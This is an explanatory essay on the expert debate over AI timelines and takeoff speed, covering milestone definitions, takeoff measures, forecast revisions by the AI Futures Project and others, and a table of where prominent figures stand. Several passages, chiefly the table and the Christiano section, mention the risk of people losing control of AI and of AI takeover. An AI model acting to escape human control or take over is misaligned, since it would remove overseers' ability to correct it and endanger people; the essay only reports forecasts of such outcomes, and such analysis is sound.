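# The expert debate over AI timelines and takeoff speed

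## What do experts mean by AI timelines and takeoff?

Experts disagree about when artificial intelligence will match the best human specialists, how fast it will improve after that, and how soon it will affect the rest of the world. Some expect AI to run AI research by itself within a year or two and then become far more capable than people. Others expect AI to be a powerful but fairly ordinary technology that, like electricity, will take decades to spread through firms and institutions.

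A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone. A single year makes a poor forecast, because it leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median for full automation of coding in mid-2032 and still left a one-in-ten chance that it would take until after 2085. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.)

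Takeoff is the period between a first milestone, usually roughly human-level AI, and a much higher one, usually superintelligence or a transformed economy. Takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts. The main reason to expect a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If the loop is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating, people call the result an intelligence explosion. Diffusion is a separate process, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention.

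A person can hold almost any combination of views on timelines and takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three events that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; products and workflows come to use it; and it starts to affect productivity, labor markets or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first event and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. AI could also improve very fast inside a laboratory while the economy outside barely changes. Some people find this combination the most worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress.

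Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but the answers may be correlated, and people disagree about whether short timelines go with fast or slow takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, short timelines tend to come with fast takeoffs, partly because some of the same parameters drive both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model, isn't sure this is right, because if the key milestones come late, a vast amount of computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also links short timelines to slow takeoff, and adds that a year during takeoff is more valuable than a year before it, so it makes sense to give up time before takeoff to gain time during it.

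### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most famous milestone and the worst defined. Roughly, it means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. OpenAI's charter specifies most economically valuable work instead. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a scheme from Google DeepMind researchers that compares AI with people skilled at each task. "Competent" AGI outperforms 50% of them, "expert" AGI 90%, and superintelligent AI all of them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question the whole idea, because the usual definition takes humans as the model of generality and they doubt that humans are general.

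The choice of definition can outweigh everything else in a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, separate questions about when machines would outperform people at every task and when every occupation would be fully automated produced median dates 69 years apart. An essay in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, estimates that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, recommends naming the specific development one means, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

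The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" only as a loose label and forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones. The table below places these milestones between AGI and the economic outcome that many people care about most.

| Milestone | What would count as reaching it |
| --- | --- |
| AGI | No agreed test; roughly, most cognitive work at about human level |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
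| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Superintelligence | AI beats the best experts at practically every cognitive task; the AI Futures Project also requires a wide margin |
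| Economic transformation | Society changes at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, or world economic growth speeds up about tenfold |

AGI's place on this ladder depends on how it is defined. Under a less demanding definition it comes before the Automated Coder, and under a more demanding one it is nearly the same as TED-AI.

The coding and research milestones are thought experiments about which workers a company would give up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the Automated Coder in terms of firing the engineers. A company that had one might well keep every engineer, though, because people and AI together could still outperform AI alone. The formal definition compares two companies, one with AI coders but no human coders, and the other with human coders but no AI. The Automated Coder has arrived when the first company works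 as fast as the second while using no more than 5% of its computing power to run the AI coders.

A Superhuman AI Researcher must do that and also match the best human researcher in what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from results. The group treats coding ability and taste as separate milestones because coding ability lets a laboratory run experiments faster, while taste makes each experiment more valuable. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

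The Planned Obsolescence essay uses a different test. It counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. This can be harder to achieve than outperforming the best unaided humans, because it compares AI alone with people and AI working together. Even if an AI outperforms the best unaided humans, progress might slow considerably without people working alongside it.

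TED-AI extends the comparison from AI research to everything a person can do at a computer. It need not do all of this work at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies. Superintelligence must exceed the best humans by some margin, or it would hardly differ from TED-AI. The AI Futures Project sets this margin at twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Other writers use the term more loosely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the latest forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) at one point counts even a Superhuman AI Researcher as superintelligence.

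Economic transformation looks like the easiest milestone to observe, except under one common definition that depends on AI's potential effect on growth. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for AI forecasting, has described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming everyone used it wherever that was profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay by Kokotajlo, quotes this as the standard definition. Because the definition assumes widespread use, it ignores how long adoption takes. AI could meet it years before growth changed, so a forecast of transformative AI in this sense is a forecast about capability.

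Recursive self-improvement also lacks a milestone of its own. Mowshowitz concedes that it has no single starting moment, though there may be a point after which it has clearly begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved. He would also track the dates of bleaker events, such as the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

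The older measure of takeoff speed is clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014), counting from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People now generally call a one-year takeoff from AGI to superintelligence fast, though it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

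In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed a measure based on world output. By this measure, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would already transform the world. In the fast scenario he argued against, annual growth goes from 3% to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

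Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast compared with ordinary economic growth. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires sustained growth of about 19% a year, and much faster growth would soon follow. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with a toy model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, human output stays fixed at 100, and AI output triples every year.

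| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over the four years before it, just short of the doubling needed for a slow takeoff. If AI output grew slightly less than threefold a year, the takeoff would count as slow. This example is therefore roughly at the border, and even here AI goes from about 1% of human output to matching it in four years. The growth figures alone would have shown nothing unusual in year 1.

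History mostly fits Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. A takeoff faster than "slow" would therefore be the first exception in about 5,000 years. This is decent evidence for Christiano, but the data for early periods are thin, and the older exception seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, the kind of event people compare transformative AI to.

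Some of the confusion arises because "slow" in this debate often means smooth. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, treats speed and continuity as separate dimensions, and progress can indeed be both continuous and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, with no point much higher than the one a millimeter away, but would still be dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI progresses gradually throughout, yet goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

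A smooth takeoff might even finish sooner than a sharp one. Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that if progress is smooth, useful AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously used AI to build AI until near the end. Raemon wants people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have more time than they do. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, replied that this is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, whose date isn't fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, measured from today.

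Yudkowsky's deeper objection is to measuring takeoff by world output. Regulation and institutional habit tend to keep output growing at its usual rate, and an AI powerful enough to change that may do so all at once. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until the world abruptly ended. If that happens, economic statistics will never show a takeoff in time to be useful. Kokotajlo makes the milder objection that the point of no return could come well before growth accelerates. Both objections seem right as warnings against relying on output to signal danger, but they don't show that Christiano's prediction is wrong.

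Cotra offers a third measure in the Planned Obsolescence essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*. It compares future progress in fields like batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft with their average rate of progress over the last 20 years or so. The measure is how many years of progress at the old rate each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. On the classic fast view, software improves itself until it is unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, self-improvement also depends on factories and chip plants, so the speedup is more gradual and people outside the AI companies see it coming, though the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt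 the extreme risks expect no takeoff at all. In their view, AI might make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

### Two experts who both say 2028

Two imaginary experts, Ruth and Omar, might both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Ruth expects superintelligence a year after AGI, while Omar expects decades of gradual adoption. They would appear to agree in a survey that asked only about AGI.

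They agree on very little else. Ruth thinks the first country to build AGI might be able to impose its will on the others, because a lead of six months could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Omar sees six months as an ordinary commercial head start. On safety, Omar says companies can fix flaws in the next version, as they do now, but Ruth fears that some system will be too powerful to modify safely before anyone finds the flaw. Ruth thinks a slowdown would give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives, while Omar thinks it would mostly delay the benefits.

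Omar may not have contradicted Ruth, though, because her forecast is about capability and his is about diffusion. Omar could reason, along the lines of the essay *AGI is not a milestone*, that AI affects the economy only when people across the economy adopt it, and that this takes decades however good the AI is. He could believe this and still accept that a laboratory will have superintelligence in 2029. We would need to ask him whether he doubts that superintelligence will follow quickly, or only that it will spread quickly. If he doubts only the spread, he and Ruth still disagree about jobs and growth, but much less about the danger from a system that never leaves the laboratory where it was trained.

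They may not agree about 2028 either. Suppose that by AGI Omar means DeepMind's "competent" level, AI that matches the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, while Ruth means TED-AI. Asked for dates, Omar says 2028 for competent AGI, 2045 for TED-AI and 2050 for superintelligence. Ruth says 2026, 2028 and 2029. If takeoff starts at competent AGI, Omar expects it to last 22 years and Ruth three. If it starts at TED-AI, Omar expects five years and Ruth one. Most of their apparent disagreement about takeoff is therefore about when TED-AI will arrive, which is a question of timelines, where they had seemed to agree.

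Cotra thinks this is common in practice. People who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they really do.

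## How have expert expectations changed?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published the argument that most of this debate descends from. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to set off recursive self-improvement and leave human intelligence far behind, a process he named an "intelligence explosion". The argument covers only what would happen once the machine existed, but Good separately guessed that people would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

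That guess was wrong. The argument has held up better, but it has a gap. Better designers produce an explosion only if their ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Much of today's disagreement about takeoff is about whether this condition holds.

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind, writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Both expected machines to surpass people eventually. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own code might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or hours. Hanson replied that useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and that organizations copy them or buy them from each other, so nobody gets very far ahead. He thought the economy might one day double every few weeks or months, but he expected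 that growth to happen across a whole economy, as it had with farming and industry. Both argued mostly from analogies, and no measurement available in 2008 could have settled the question.

### From analogies to trends

Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report forecast when someone would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take and reduced that amount each year to allow for better algorithms. She then projected how much computation a developer could buy as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

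The hard part is estimating how much computation is required. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, which suggests a low figure. All the computation in every nervous system over the course of evolution comes to about 10⁴¹, a hundred quadrillion times more. Estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain fall in between. Cotra put some weight on each and got a median date of around 2052. Schubert (2026) points out in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the analogy between a brain's computation and an AI's training is far from obvious, and that the date shifts by decades depending on which estimate one prefers.

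Forecasts from this period were mostly long, and they shortened when AI did better than expected on tests. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's median in 2021 as 2060. It fell to about 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. AI researchers' forecasts also shortened in the surveys behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the survey a year later, with ChatGPT released between the two.

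Schubert's own argument, from May 2026, is about who has the burden of proof. Many people dismissed talk of human-level AI because they thought beliefs about transformative technology should rest on solid evidence, such as clear empirical trends, rather than on hunches or long chains of fragile argument. Schubert calls this attitude epistemic conservatism and has some sympathy with it. By that standard, Good's argument was speculation and Bio Anchors wasn't much better, so a cautious person could reasonably assume AGI was a long way off.

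Schubert thinks the same caution no longer favors long timelines because there are now trends to extrapolate. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, measures time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes at a given success rate. At the three-month doubling time Schubert cites, AI could reach month-long tasks within a few years. METR's tasks are unusually well defined, so the trend may not carry over to messier work. Extrapolating revenue requires even less theory. People who use a product every day and keep paying for it are less likely to be wrong about its value than investors, who may be in a bubble. Anyone who expects very long timelines must now predict that revenue growth will slow dramatically.

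Expert surveys complicate this argument, because a conservative would normally defer to experts. In one survey Schubert discusses, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert gives this little weight because the respondents may not have absorbed the scenario and probably haven't thought much about AI and growth. That may well be right, but someone who sets experts aside when they disagree with a trend is relying on judgment again, which the conservative wanted to avoid.

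Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, makes the more basic objection that fast revenue growth is compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI that earns a lot of money and never becomes AGI. Without a causal explanation, nobody can tell from a trend when it will stop, just as a car's acceleration doesn't show that it will eventually pass the speed of light. This seems correct, though it also counts against anyone who is confident the trend will stop soon.

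### The swings of 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Expectations then moved quickly, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

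The excitement had a technical basis. Companies improved these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. People hoped the skill would carry over to work that is hard to check, because training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well.

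During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. The models got much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which is hard to repeat. A company can increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there aren't enough chips in the world to give every ordinary question 100 minutes. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as efficient, per unit of computation, as the older method of training models to predict text. The research group Epoch AI later objected that the data behind this estimate were thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031.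 A year later they expected it in November 2033.

Timelines then shortened again. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become hugely popular over the winter, and in early February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Both models were much better at carrying out long software tasks by themselves. The hope of early 2025 still hadn't come true, because this ability came from training specifically on such tasks. 80,000 Hours warned at the time that nobody yet knew whether the technology was improving faster or had simply become useful enough for many people to adopt at once.

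Many forecasters revised their AGI timelines in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) covers people who had given at least two dated forecasts for roughly similar definitions of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most of them shifted their forecasts to earlier dates. In 2025, only Todd did so, while several others shifted to later dates. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The definitions are only loosely comparable, but the chart follows the same individuals over time, so a change in who was forecasting can't explain the pattern.

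### One group's record

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts, with reasons, to show what these revisions consist of. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then research during 2027, with superintelligence by the end of the year. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but its median forecasts were later because AGI couldn't come much sooner and could easily come much later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast. Several newspapers nonetheless took it as a confident prediction and later reported that the group had delayed it.

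The dates below are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | Lifland 2030 (for a somewhat stronger milestone) | | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | Both about 1.5 years earlier than in January |
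| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | | All authors: probably during 2027 | All authors: 35–65% chance before 2028 |

In January 2026 the group moved its dates later, partly because it had corrected its own model and partly because events were running somewhat behind the scenario. The April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), used new time-horizon data, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also came to think that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

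By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred coding uplift to time horizon as a measure, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The group's simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's employee surveys, the same calculation gives November 2027. The group also extrapolated from revenue, and for Kokotajlo all three methods gave similar dates.

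The question also changed in August. Until then, the group hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. From August, it explicitly forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so the dates from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

The November revision was mostly a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These are better evidence for 2027 than the February date, which relies on rare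 simulations from a model that had just failed. The group looked for the cause of that failure but reached no strong conclusions.

### How far apart are forecasters now?

Other people's expectations also changed in November. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If superintelligence arrives by late 2027, the slow takeoff he predicted in 2018 can happen only if the economy takes years to respond. So he now gives substantial odds to something close to the fast takeoff he argued against.

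Patel's own change was larger. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he had argued for a year and a half that AI was less useful because it learned poorly on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics did much to convince him. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Ord objects that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replies that AI companies mostly need answers to well-defined questions, such as which change makes training more efficient.

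Some experts expect slower progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher, had earlier argued on Patel's podcast that AGI was 30 years away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil's median estimate for full automation is now 2040. Even so, Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

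A broader panel expects AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group considered 80% likely, so they would be later without that assumption.

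The milestone was also different. The AI had to be on sale, outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The conditions on commercial release, cost and recognition could all add time, but they seem unlikely to account for two decades. TED-AI has to match top experts, so it would easily meet the panel's standard of ability. Most of the gap therefore looks like real disagreement about capability, though the survey came before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment.

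### Should frequent revision count against the forecasters?

Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect next year's evidence to shorten their timelines, they should shorten them now. By this standard, forecasters look too cautious over the long run. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. Mowshowitz similarly complains that in November 2026 many people seemed to be making updates they should have made months before.

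The record also offers some support for skeptics. In December 2022 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about four and a half years away, and three years later, in January 2026, it was about five years away. Some of the reasons for the changes are also weak. In the AI Futures Project's account, Lifland admits to forgetting exactly why two of the revisions happened, and thinks one was at least partly due to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

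A revision to a forecast matters more when it is large relative to the forecaster's stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so moving the middle of that range by six months is a small change. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, so surprising evidence counts more heavily against his forecast. The agreement among his three methods was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because he had chosen the inputs to all of them. The group conceded that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views.

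Forecasters who revise less haven't done better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium problem was about 2054, 28 years too late. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These were mostly forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, though, and accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that someone is right about superintelligence. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

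Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) makes the best case that the latest revisions went too far. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines already accept may come soon. They doubt that an AI that is superhuman at AI research would quickly become superhuman at everything else, because it would need data from other fields that take time to collect. METR's assessment doesn't cover that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

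## Who counts as a skeptic and who as an optimist?

Next to Kokotajlo, Tadepalli is a skeptic. Next to someone who thinks language models are a dead end, Tadepalli is a believer.

The label "skeptic" covers at least five doubts. A person can doubt that AI will ever be very powerful, that it will be powerful soon, that takeoff will be fast, that society will change quickly, or that the danger is great. Anyone with the first doubt will usually have most of the others too, but otherwise a person can easily hold one without the rest. Omar, the imaginary expert who expects adoption to take decades, may doubt only that society will change quickly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that AGI would come soon, and in 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that it would not arrive by 2029. He still thought AI was dangerous, and a year later he urged the US Senate to regulate it. Smith (2026),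 in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, complains that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near. If AI can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, doubting that one will happen is not a reason to worry less.

"Optimist" is ambiguous because it can mean expecting rapid progress or expecting a good outcome. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and thinks people will probably lose control of it unless AI companies slow down substantially, so he is an optimist only in the first sense. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is closer to being an optimist only in the second. In a 2024 interview, he argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of podcast interviews, classes him as an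 optimist for that reason.

The two senses often conflict. Koçak and colleagues cataloged the reasons podcast guests gave for not fearing extinction, and one of the main reasons, given by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Those ten are optimistic about the outcome because they are skeptical about progress, so news of faster progress should make them more worried. Such news would weaken LeCun's argument that countermeasures will keep up with threats slightly less. It therefore helps to specify whether a person is skeptical about timelines, takeoff, diffusion or risk.

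### Where some prominent people stand

The table gives each person's answers to three of these questions, with the date of each statement. It has gaps because people rarely answer all three in one place.

| Person | When? | How fast after that? | How will it turn out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (November 2026) | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Probably a large acceleration | Probably loss of control, unless companies slow down substantially |
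| Paul Christiano (November 2026) | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Possibly a rapid intelligence explosion | About a 10% risk of AI takeover within a year |
| Dario Amodei (2024–2026) | AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything most likely in 2026 or 2027 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years | Enormous benefits if people manage the risks |
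| Ege Erdil (November 2026) | Median of 2040 for full automation | 10–20% chance of a software-driven explosion within three years | Does not expect AI to kill everyone in the next few years |
| Ramez Naam (September 2026) | | No intelligence explosion soon | |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) | | Transformation over decades | AI can remain under human control |
| Yann LeCun (2024) | | Gradual | Risks overstated and manageable |
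| Gary Marcus (2022–2023) | Bet against AGI by 2029 | | Serious harm without regulation |

The last three rows predate the mathematical results and the METR assessment that led many forecasters to revise their views in the autumn of 2026, and any of these people may have changed their minds since. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who proposed the normal-technology view, which rests mainly on the claim that AI will spread slowly. Naam, a technologist and novelist, made his argument in a guest post on Smith's blog.

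Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is hard to place because he is an optimist in both senses, but his optimism in the second sense is heavily conditional. He gave his dates in early 2025, when he also said such AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030. His claim about biology is from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, which suggests he doesn't expect only benefits.

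Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence also assumes that nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that on the full-speed path superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the year at least 30% of the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The two estimates are compatible because a disaster could come more than a year from now or take some form other than a takeover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano had told an audience in Toronto a week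 earlier that the risk of takeover was high within three years.

### What is Erdil skeptical about?

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has been a standard example of someone with long timelines. In 2023 he thought AI that could do any remote job was about 40 years away. In 2025 he debated Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, about when annual US economic growth would exceed 5% for several years in a row. Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years, and Erdil's was 30 to 35.

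Barnett pointed out that AI had become capable at games, language and mathematics within about a decade. He thought perhaps one or two major abilities remained, chiefly agency, meaning the ability to plan and act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation. Erdil replied that the computing power used for AI had grown a billionfold in that decade, an increase nobody could repeat. He said another thousandfold increase might add one more ability, though not necessarily the one the economy needed, and that in his experience solving one problem revealed another.

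Erdil also cited simple puzzles that defeated models capable of recalling obscure theorems. In one, a password was in one of 16 files, and if any file was empty, so were all the files numbered below it. The password had to be in the last file, because otherwise all the files would be empty, but the models opened files more or less at random. In another, looking in one of ten files cost $1 and finding the password paid $3. The models chose to look, even though the first look would return only 30 cents on average.

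Barnett had seen similar failures and thought engineers might fix them within a few years. The two men worked at the same organization and had mostly the same facts, but their forecasts were about 20 years apart. Much of the gap came from different guesses about how many hard problems were left, a number that is difficult to estimate because it includes problems nobody has run into yet.

By November 2026 Erdil's views had changed a lot. Patel invited him and Kokotajlo to debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he expected. Their main disagreement was about a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips is fixed, and so, roughly, is the supply of real-world data. Better AIs find much more efficient ways to use both, which produces still better AIs, and the loop continues long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this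 a "10-20%" chance over the next three years; Patel's summary gives only the top of that range, 20%. Kokotajlo's figure is over 50%.

The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is smaller than it sounds. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that is four times likelier if the explosion is coming than if it isn't. If he started from 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times likelier. A few surprising reports from inside AI companies could move him that far, and a few disappointing ones could lower Kokotajlo's estimate.

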